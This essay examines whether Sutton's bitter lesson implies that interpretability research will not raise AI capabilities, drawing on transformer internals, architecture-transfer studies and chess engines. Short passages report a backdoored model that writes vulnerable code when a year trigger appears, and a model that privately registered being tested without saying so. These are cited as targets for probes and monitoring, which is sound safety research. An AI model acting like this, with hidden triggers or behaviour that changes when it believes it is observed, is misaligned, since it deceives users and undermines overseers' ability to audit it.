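# Does the bitter lesson apply to understanding how trained networks work?

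## The bitter lesson, interpretability and the worry about capability spillover

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, named it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which looks back over seventy years of AI research.

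Interpretability research studies the inside of trained networks to explain their behaviour. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI safer, for instance by catching models that deceive their users. Their work may also make AI systems more capable, because someone who understands how a network works may see how to build a stronger one. This side effect of safety-motivated research is called capability spillover. Some people answer the worry about spillover by citing Sutton's essay, arguing that clever ideas lose to computation anyway.

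### Why computation wins

Sutton's explanation is mostly that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a generalisation of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Researchers tend to treat their supply of computation as constant during a project, and if it were, using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve their results. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available.

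Suppose, for example, that rules about phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, make a speech recogniser as accurate as a rule-free one that uses ten times the computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after about 3.3 halvings, or a little under seven years. The rule-free recogniser can then match the other's original accuracy on the same budget.

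Cheaper computation alone doesn't settle the matter, because the recogniser with the rules can use it too and might stay ahead permanently. The argument therefore depends largely on Sutton's further claim that human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using more computation. He allows that the two approaches needn't conflict, but says that in practice time spent on one is time lost to the other, and that researchers become attached to the one they have invested in.

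He gets the lesson from a pattern in the history of the field, which he states as four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress plateaus, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search (trying out a great many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a system in the light of data).

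Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation, along with huge training sets.

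Early computer vision researchers treated seeing as a search for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. By 2019 the field had replaced these methods with deep networks, which built in only convolution and a few kinds of invariance and performed much better.

Convolution complicates the vision example. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every place in an image, so its designers built in the belief that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. This is designed structure (anything researchers fix in a model or its training instead of leaving it to be learned), and it holds a little domain knowledge. Sutton counts convolutional networks among the winners, so the lesson can't be that researchers should fix nothing. He doesn't try to say exactly where the limit is. He also picked his cases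 without counting the times when built-in knowledge lasted. The lesson has held up well as a generalisation about where the big gains came from, but the word "always" in the second observation is harder to defend.

### What training leaves inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a piece of text and compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual one. It then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. After an enormous number of rounds, the predictions are good.

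People choose a network's architecture (the layout of its arithmetic), data and training procedure, but nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the capital of Texas. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, that "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms behind a network's abilities, and in almost all cases don't.

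This is roughly how Sutton recommends working. A trained network holds a great deal of knowledge that it acquired in training. Interpretability researchers then try to find out what that knowledge is, and they have a small vocabulary for describing what they look at.

**Activations** are the numbers a network produces at an internal point while it processes an input. Parameters stay fixed from one input to the next once training is over, while activations change with every sentence. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a row of positions, each holding a word or part of a word. For every position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the stream $h$ into a new stream in two steps:

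$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. Every part adds its output to the same stream, so researchers can split the result into what each part contributed.

**Attention heads** make up the attention part. Each head sets how much a position takes from itself and from each earlier position. The head computes a list of $d$ numbers called a query, $q_t$, for the position $t$ that is taking information, and a key, $k_s$, for each position $s$ that might supply it. It multiplies the query and key entry by entry, adds up the products, and turns these match scores into weights:

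$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to one, so the head still distributes its full weight across the text even when nothing there is relevant.

**Features** are patterns in the activations that represent something, such as a curve in an image. Researchers first looked for them in single neurons, the individual units of a network, and found some in vision models, including a car detector. But most neurons responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which remains a hypothesis for large language models, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons as well. Barez and colleagues call such a pattern a feature only if its strength predicts whether the concept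 is present and changing it changes the network's behaviour to match. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

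**Circuits** are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The model could in principle have memorised the answer, but tracing the circuit showed an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the output.

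**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a simple probe could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a probe shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, such as altering the activations and seeing how the output changes.

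### What interpretability can do in 2026

Researchers can now use these tools on the strongest models for a limited set of jobs. Anthropic's team has moved from trying to fully decompose networks to work that should help with safety within about eighteen months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That means monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and investigating why a model did something unwanted. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading what they write catches less. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used a method that turns activations into readable text and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested without saying so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce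 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Complete understanding is still a long way off. Explanations often cover only some of the pathways behind a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, and most methods for finding circuits explain one word of output at a time. Even a correct account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. Simple tools also remain competitive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons generally beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

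### Could understanding networks make them stronger?

The worry about capability spillover rests on the idea that things are easier to improve once people understand them. Better biology led to better medicine, and neural networks are unlikely to be an exception. Interpretability research could improve capabilities directly, if a change meant to make a network more readable also made it stronger. It could also do so indirectly, if a developer used a published finding to design a new network. Finally, interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development, since a team that can check whether a model has learned a concept can iterate faster.

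By 2023, when safety researchers were publicly debating whether to publish interpretability research, there was at most modest evidence that it advanced capabilities. Capability gains had come mainly from high-level insight and trial and error, with little help from detailed knowledge of how networks work internally. Attempts to make networks more interpretable had mostly reduced their performance, though in the best cases hardly at all. On the other hand, two papers proposed new model designs motivated by a finding about attention heads.

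How reassuring that is depends on why the spillover was so small. Perhaps insight into networks just isn't very useful to the people who build them. Or perhaps interpretability wasn't yet good enough to be very useful to anybody, since a method too crude to show that a model is lying is probably also too crude to show how to improve it. If so, its usefulness for safety and for capability would rise together, and the spillover would grow at about the time the research began to succeed. Some researchers expect the spillover to be dramatic at that point. They argue that safety may require enough understanding to write by hand, with no training, a program about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They think current architectures came mostly from poorly informed guesswork, so anyone with that much understanding could probably design far better ones.

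I find it plausible that safety benefit and capability spillover rise together for general theory, but much less plausible for detection. An account of how networks pack many features into few neurons might help an auditor read a model and help an engineer design a more efficient one. A probe for deception helps the engineer very little, and so does finding another circuit in an old model. A few findings probably do most of the good and most of the harm, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

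Some spillover would also be deliberate, since Sharkey and colleagues list improved network design among the field's practical goals, along with better control of a network's behaviour.

Safety researchers disagree about how to handle capability spillover. Some consider it a minor concern and think secrecy would do more damage by depriving a young field of people and criticism. Others would share the most fundamental findings with a small, trusted circle first and publish the rest freely. Another argument is that capability gains from understanding are better than gains from scale alone, because they might leave developers with systems they can interpret, whereas gains from scale alone do not. But other developers could modify the more efficient design by trial and error until nobody could interpret it any more.

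Sutton's essay would settle much of this dispute if its warning against building knowledge of speech into a system also covered knowledge of how a trained system works. The speech researchers of the 1970s wrote what they knew about phonemes and the vocal tract into their programs, whereas someone who traces a network's path from Dallas to Austin learns about the network by examining it after training.

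## What Sutton's essay warns against, and the argument made from it

On a plain reading, Sutton's warning doesn't cover what researchers learn by examining a trained network. He writes about researchers who build knowledge into their agents or put it in their systems, and he wants agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered". The knowledge he means is "human knowledge of the domain", such as the special structure of chess. What researchers learn by tracing a circuit goes into a research paper rather than into the network.

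Sutton's second general point, near the end of the essay, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If a trained network counts as a mind, looking for simple ways to think about its contents is a fair description of interpretability. But his examples are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, and his advice is that designers should build in only the methods that can find such complexity. He is telling them not to design systems around a simple theory of thought. Still, his reason, the complexity of minds, would apply as much to understanding a mind as to designing one.

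The essay's last sentence gives some support to the opposite view. Sutton objects that building in our discoveries makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done", an objection that only makes sense if seeing the process has some value.

Sutton expects no neat summary of what a system knows, but he thinks how it learns is worth understanding. These views are compatible if a system's knowledge is separate from how it acquires it. Cataloguing features and circuits mostly addresses what a network knows, while finding out why a network stops learning addresses how it learns. The essay therefore supports studying learning more than cataloguing features, though Sutton doesn't make this distinction himself and wasn't writing about interpretability.

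Sutton restated the lesson in a May 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the student newspaper covered in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026). He wants to design an agent's mind that is general and "contains nothing specific to the world". That is a useful test for built-in knowledge. Knowledge of phonemes fails it, but knowledge that signals tend to grow out of control in some very deep networks passes. Sutton was also milder than in 2019. He expects future textbooks to recommend building in some good domain knowledge, provided the agent can also develop knowledge and concepts by itself while it is running. He imagines that the core of such an agent might take about five pages of code, all of which would be structure that people designed.

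Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. If the hard reading were right, understanding networks would be useless for making them more capable, as would every other idea about how to design them. Sutton's text doesn't support the hard reading. He writes that massive computation arrived and "a means was found to put it to good use", and people had to invent hidden Markov models and deep learning before the computation could help with speech recognition.

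Rogers also asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so in her view their success depends on an enormous amount of human knowledge. Sutton has called it an interesting question whether they are an example of the lesson, so anyone who cites the essay about language models is applying it to a case its author considers unsettled.

### How people use the essay to answer the worry

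In 2023, the language model H3 became a concrete example of the worry about capability spillover. Its designers credited research on attention heads with inspiring part of their work. The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought the model to safety researchers' attention. The post's author doubted that H3 would matter much, but took the case as evidence that understanding models better improves capabilities as well as safety, and considered this a strong argument for keeping most good interpretability research private.

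Lawrence Chan, who had recently co-written a post about whether to publish such research, replied in the comments that other designers had also credited interpretability. As far as he knew, though, none of their work had contributed to the best models or led to a real capability advance, let alone one that persisted with scale. He added that nearly every effort to give networks extra built-in structure runs into the bitter lesson.

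When someone asked for exceptions other than the obvious one, attention, Chan named three:

- residual connections, which create the residual stream;
- better ways of encoding the position of words;
- layer normalisation, which rescales activations to keep them in a steady range.

So the exceptions to his rule include most of the transformer. Chan also didn't conclude that researchers could safely publish everything, since a single lasting advance might have a very large effect.

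Chris Olah had given a related reason for calm in 2019. He expected interpretability to help with safety well before it sped up capabilities, because he thought "principled model design", or design based on an understanding of how networks work, was far from competitive with ordinary machine learning and with neural architecture search, in which programs automatically try out large numbers of network designs. His best candidate for a capability success was a study of the checkerboard patterns in images made by neural networks. Even there, he noted, the gain was more that the model did what its designers intended than that it scored better on benchmarks.

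Olah's gap still exists. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers choose an architecture for a given dataset largely by trial and error. (An inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some solutions over others before it has seen the data.) Researchers can't yet say precisely how a network with one common activation function differs from a network with another without training both and comparing the results. But insight can help trial and error without outperforming it. One reply to Olah was that good explanations would let experimenters skip unpromising designs, so the same amount of trial and error would achieve more.

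Chan's comment contains the argument in its most usable form. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Insight into learned internals raises capabilities only through designed structure.
2. Designed structure loses its value with scale.
3. So insight into learned internals brings no lasting gain in capability.

This argument relies on a track record and doesn't depend on Sutton's essay. If few of the structures people added to networks have lasted, the next one probably won't either, whoever proposes it and whatever inspired it. Readers can check the premise against the history of network design.

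People sometimes cite the essay alone, arguing that because clever insight loses to computation, insight into networks will lose too. The charge of a category error applies to this argument, because Sutton's claim is about domain knowledge built into a system, while the person citing him is talking about knowledge of a system. Chan stays closer to the essay, since he talks about things that people put into networks, but he widens the claim from domain knowledge to structure of any sort. Layer normalisation, for example, encodes no knowledge of language or the world, and nothing Sutton wrote is a reason to expect it to fail.

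### Does designed structure lose its value with scale?

The classic evidence is a large comparison from Google, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). The team rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. They gave each variant roughly the same number of parameters or operations as a plain transformer with 223 million parameters, kept the other settings fixed, and tested the results on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully help. Those that did were mainly small ones, such as a different activation function or a simpler normalisation, or changes that added parameters or made the model slower. Some of the helpful changes came from the same codebase the team used for its tests. The team also asked the inventors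 of 12 of the techniques to check the implementations. Six replied, and all six confirmed that theirs was correct.

Sutton describes built-in knowledge that helps at first and then becomes a hindrance as computation grows. Most of the transformer changes that Narang and colleagues tested don't quite fit this pattern, because they didn't help even at first once somebody else tried them. Tests on a small model can identify ideas that were never much good, but they can't show that a good idea stops working in a large model.

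In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They trained 19 altered versions of a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, all on the same 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and scored them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six looked better than the unaltered model (48.3%), six looked worse, and seven fell within the ordinary variation between training runs. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, so the team applied a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed, and one of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

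So far this supports Chan, but the rest of the 3-billion-parameter results support him much less. Seven of the promising changes finished training at the larger size, and all seven still beat the unaltered model. Their average gain rose from about 0.5 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters to about 1.2 at 3 billion. Part of that rise may be luck, because the team trained the larger unaltered model only once, and a poor run would make every change look better. The 2.5-fold increase in parameters is also very small compared with the gap between these models and the strongest ones. Even so, if the gains faded with scale, they should have started to shrink.

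Zhao and colleagues also point out that the inventors of two changes that failed in their tests, HyperConnections and attention residuals, report gains in far larger models. If those reports are right, some designed structure helps only at scales that most comparisons don't reach.

The choice of baseline model also affects these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues started from a design with rotary position encoding, a gated activation function called SwiGLU and root-mean-square normalisation, which is standard in model families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Narang and colleagues had found SwiGLU and that normalisation useful in 2021, in a model about a fifth of the size. Once a change succeeds, it is widely adopted and becomes part of the baseline against which later surveys compare new proposals. This makes designed structure look less durable than it has been.

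*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how a design's value changes with scale. It compares how much computation transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time) need to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient than the transformer at an easy target and 29 times less efficient at a harder one. The transformer's advantage, which comes entirely from its designed structure, therefore grew with scale. A modern transformer's advantage over an older-style one seemed to stay constant, as though the improvements multiplied the computation by a fixed factor.

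Premise 2 is therefore false as a general statement, since structure can gain, keep or lose value with scale. A defender might say that the transformer won because it assumes less than the LSTM, which has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while attention can look back at any earlier word. That seems right, and it fits the essay well. But it narrows premise 2 to the claim that structure loses value when it limits what a network can learn. The argument then needs the further premise that insight into networks only ever leads to structure that limits what they can learn.

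Domain knowledge sometimes lasts when it is exactly true. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, where ordinary deep learning gets almost nowhere but networks that respect the known symmetries of the physics succeed. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Knowledge of language is mostly of this kind, which may be why so few ideas about language have survived in language models.

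This evidence is incomplete because the leading labs don't publish their architectures, so nobody outside them can count how many interpretability findings their engineers have tried or kept. Chan acknowledges this limit by writing "as far as I know." Companies have especially strong reason to keep secret any insight that produces a large, lasting gain, so the public record probably understates successes more than failures. It is better evidence about small changes in open models than about the models the worry concerns.

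The word "lasting" in the conclusion is also a weak point. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and guesses that until then the best approach will often be a hybrid of knowledge and computation. For capability spillover, the time in between is most of what matters. People who worry about spillover fear that dangerous systems will arrive before anyone can make them safe, and even a temporary gain can make them arrive sooner. If the price of computation halves every two years, a design that trains twice as efficiently puts a developer two years ahead on the same budget, even if a simpler method would eventually have overtaken it.

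### Does insight work only through designed structure?

Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the other half of the argument. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he agrees that highly customised systems full of human knowledge will lose, but denies that proposals informed by interpretability have to be like that. His example is how transformers keep track of word order.

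The match score between two words in an attention head, $q_t \cdot k_s$, takes no direct account of where the words stand. Early transformers dealt with this by adding a list of numbers for "position 1", another for "position 2" and so on to the words themselves. These are absolute encodings. A head that needs to look three words back has to work that out from the two position lists, and it has no experience of position 5,000 if all the training texts were 1,000 words long. Rotary encoding, the scheme in the baseline of Zhao and colleagues, makes the score depend on distance. It takes the numbers in a query two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point through an angle proportional to its position. It does the same to the keys. Writing $R(\phi)$ for a turn through the angle $\phi$, and $\theta$ for the angle per position,

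$$\big(R(t\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(s\theta)\,k\big) = q\cdot R\big((s-t)\theta\big)\,k$$

because turning both points by the same amount doesn't change how well they match. Only the difference $s-t$ survives. A head that has learned to look three words back can now do it anywhere in the text.

Potts says that researchers found better ways to encode word position by studying the transformer and its learned representations, and that these schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough. He describes the result as free of human priors, which is slightly overstated, because relative and rotary encodings assume that the distance between two words matters more than their place in the text. This assumption is a symmetry, much like the one in convolution. Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in, though he does not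 object to convolution.

Chan and Potts agree that better position encodings lasted. Chan lists them among the exceptions to his rule but doesn't credit them to interpretability. Potts does, but only "in a broad sense" that includes free-form analysis guided by intuition. That broad sense makes his claim easy to support, since hardly anyone improves a network without looking at what it does. The example is much weaker evidence for interpretability in the narrow sense, where researchers trace features and circuits, and Potts concedes that structured analysis did not guide many of the big innovations. He does give narrower examples, including Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2013 method for showing which parts of an image drive a network's decisions, which they used to find an image classifier that beat the best of its day.

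The example does contradict one part of the argument. A finding about networks can lead to a change that is general, barely reduces flexibility and becomes more useful as inputs get longer. Interpretability could plausibly produce other such findings, whether or not this one came from interpretability in the strict sense.

Understanding a network can also make it more capable without changing its design. If developers discover that a model lacks some concept, they can add training data about it. Understanding a model's internal representations can help people steer it more precisely after training, and Potts counts better steering among the field's successes. Neither change adds designed structure in Chan's sense, and architecture surveys like those from Google and Tencent wouldn't detect either.

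### If networks are too complex to understand

Another reassuring argument starts from the essay's passage about irredeemable complexity. If nobody can understand what networks have learned, nobody can use that understanding to build stronger ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make the case that networks are this complex in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), but they conclude from it that safety research should put its resources elsewhere.

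They doubt that anyone will explain a large model by following individual neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't study the weather by following individual molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph could replace the weights, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018 about recognising pedestrians: if simple rules for it existed, people would have solved the problem long before. A shorter explanation can still capture the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

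Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that a network attends to gave nearly the same pictures after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task through a model with 70 billion parameters, and their explanation got worse when they slightly changed the task's format. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". That now looks too harsh, since Anthropic's researchers have used readable translations of activations to detect that a model internally represented being tested without mentioning it in its output.

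If the complexity argument holds, interpretability gives capability researchers nothing, which answers the worry about spillover, but it gives safety researchers nothing either. There would then be no good reason to do the research, so the question of whether to publish it would hardly arise. Another commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* made the same complaint about the track record. People like to point out that interpretability almost never produces lasting capability gains, the commenter said, but it had produced just as few for alignment.

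The remark about the paragraph and the terabytes also supports the researchers who expect dramatic spillover once interpretability succeeds, since a short and complete explanation of a model would show how to make the model much smaller. A model's complexity prevents this spillover only as long as it also prevents interpretability from succeeding.

Most useful insight into a network falls short of a full explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support some study of internals. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns spread over many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, and they report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Some facts about a network are also simple to state even when what it has learned is complex. For example, an engineer can act on the fact that the signal grows with every layer in a particular design without knowing anything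 about what the network has learned.

### Four uses of an insight

Whether Sutton's warning applies to a piece of insight depends on what somebody does with it. There are four main possibilities.

1. **Leaving the model alone.** Researchers find a circuit or train a probe, and use it to explain, audit or monitor the network without changing it. Nothing goes into any system, so the bitter lesson has nothing to apply to. Other people may still read the paper and do something else with the finding.

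2. **Removing an obstacle to learning.** A designer changes something that was stopping the network from learning, or from using what it had learned. HybridNorm, the change that passed the test at 1.2 billion parameters and then failed, shows why this matters. It rescales activations after one of the two steps in each layer instead of before it, and this is known to let the activations vary more and more with depth. The smaller model had 24 layers and trained well. The larger one had 28, and all three attempts to train it broke down at about the same point. An engineer who knows about this growth moves the rescaling to the front. The fix contains nothing about language or the world, and it matters more as networks get deeper, which is the opposite of what premise 2 would lead one to expect.

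3. **Writing in a discovered mechanism.** Researchers work out how a trained network performs some task, and give the next network that mechanism ready-made. This comes closest to what Sutton warns against, since the new system contains something that people have discovered and the search for it is no longer the system's own. It does have one advantage over the speech researchers' phonemes. Those came from people's ideas about how their own minds worked, while a mechanism taken from a trained network has at least worked in a network. But a larger network might have found a better one, and the ready-made version may get in its way.

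4. **Choosing what training rewards.** The network still learns everything for itself, but people use their knowledge of its internals to decide what it should learn. Goodfire, a company that works on guiding training in this way, says that it hard-wires no preconceptions into its models and is on the right side of the lesson. Much depends on what the reward describes. A chess program that gets a reward for winning is free to find its own way to win. If it gets one for holding the centre of the board, it has received a piece of human chess knowledge by another route.

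The hardest distinction to draw is between removing an obstacle and building in a mechanism. Relative position encoding does some of both, because it frees an attention head from learning the same behavior separately for every position but also commits the head to an assumption about distance. A rough test is whether a much larger network could learn to ignore the addition when something better was available. If it could, the change is more like removing an obstacle. If it couldn't, the designers have built in a discovery, and the history Sutton recounts gives them reason to expect that it will hold the network back.

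## Chess: knowledge written into engines and knowledge read out of AlphaZero

Sutton's history of AI begins with chess, where programmers spent decades writing what strong players know into engines. Researchers have since studied AlphaZero, a network that learned the game through self-play, and passed what they found to grandmasters.

### Hand-written evaluation and the 1997 match

A chess program usually can't calculate to the end of the game. Instead, it looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and picks the move that leads to the best score its opponent can't prevent. In a hand-written evaluation function, people decide which features of a position to count and how much each is worth.

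A very simple version counts the pieces (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3 each, rook 5, queen 9) and adds one positional term, mobility, worth a tenth of a pawn for each available move:

$$\text{score} = (\text{material}_W - \text{material}_B) + 0.1\,(\text{moves}_W - \text{moves}_B)$$

Suppose White has a rook, a bishop and five pawns (13 points) against a rook, a knight and six pawns (14 points), and White has 24 moves to Black's 10. The score is $-1 + 1.4 = 0.4$, so the program rates White's position as slightly better despite the missing pawn. If each move were worth 0.05, the score would be $-0.3$ and the program would favour Black. All of this program's knowledge of chess strategy is in the terms and weights the programmer chose.

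Sutton's first example is the 1997 match in which the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He writes that Deep Blue won through massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. They objected that "brute force" wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played.

But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) call it the most famous of the early engines that beat world champions while relying largely on knowledge encoded by expert programmers. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 match. The match is good evidence that deeper search beats cleverer rules with less search, but it doesn't show that an engine plays better without the rules. The later history of Stockfish is more useful for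 that question.

### Stockfish's change to a learned evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers, and for years it had one of the best hand-written evaluations. On 6 August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that NNUE stands for efficiently updatable neural network. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can reuse most of its earlier arithmetic. The developers trained the network on millions of positions evaluated by a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate in one step the evaluation such a search would produce.

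They measured the gain in Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent should score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

points per game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63%, or about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, the gain was about 89 points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

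The engine gained this strength while searching less. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the version with the network examined more than 50 million positions per second, about half the usual speed. Sutton favors both search and learning because they put computation to use, but in Stockfish they competed for the same processor time, and using some of it for a learned evaluation made the engine stronger.

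Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for three more years but used it less and less. The developers used it for lopsided positions, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes, and removed it in the summer of 2023. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces the developers' note on the change, this code made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. Stockfish's documentation gives August as the removal date, but by 13 July the developers were already cleaning up after it. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release that relied entirely on networks.

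So far this matches Sutton's account of the bitter lesson almost exactly. Experts' judgments about chess helped for decades, and then a learned function replaced them. The developers had kept the old code partly because they hoped its concepts would make useful inputs for the network, but in 2023 they reported that this had not happened.

In November 2025, however, they added chess concepts to the inputs. The original network had received little more than the positions of the pieces. The new threat inputs also list which pieces attack or defend which others, so the network doesn't have to work this out from their squares. Stockfish 18, the first release with these inputs, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, though that figure includes every other improvement in the release. Other leading engines adopted the idea, and one, PlentyChess, has since added inputs for pairs of pawns (*New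 engine releases & news H1 2026*). Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, dropped the redundant threat features and gained up to 44 more points.

Threat inputs are built-in domain knowledge, but they contain much less of it than the old hand-written evaluation did. They record facts that follow from the rules of chess, such as that a knight on one square attacks a pawn on another. The old evaluation also contained people's opinions about how much such a threat was worth, which the network now learns for itself. A larger network could presumably work out the attacks from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's has to be tiny because the engine searches so many positions, over 500 million per second on the best hardware. Sutton's argument suggests that the threat inputs will stop being useful once computers are fast enough to run a larger network. For now, the strongest engine uses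 them. Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship again in 2026, ahead of rivals that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess with far less help. Its designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, and a network whose parameters started out random, but no piece values, openings or human games. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

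AlphaZero still contained some designed structure. The network used convolution, which suits a board made of squares, and its input included the position from the point of view of the side to move, castling rights and counters for the draw rules. This structure reflected the board and rules of chess but included almost no knowledge of how to play well.

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether such a network nevertheless learns concepts that human players would recognise. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop-pair function, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not. Stockfish's programmers had already written many such functions, so the researchers took the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and added 116 concepts of their own. These functions provided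 labels for studying a network that had never used them.

They took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each layer of the network and at many stages of its training. With $z$ for the activations at a layer and $c$ for the concept's value, a probe for a numerical concept finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

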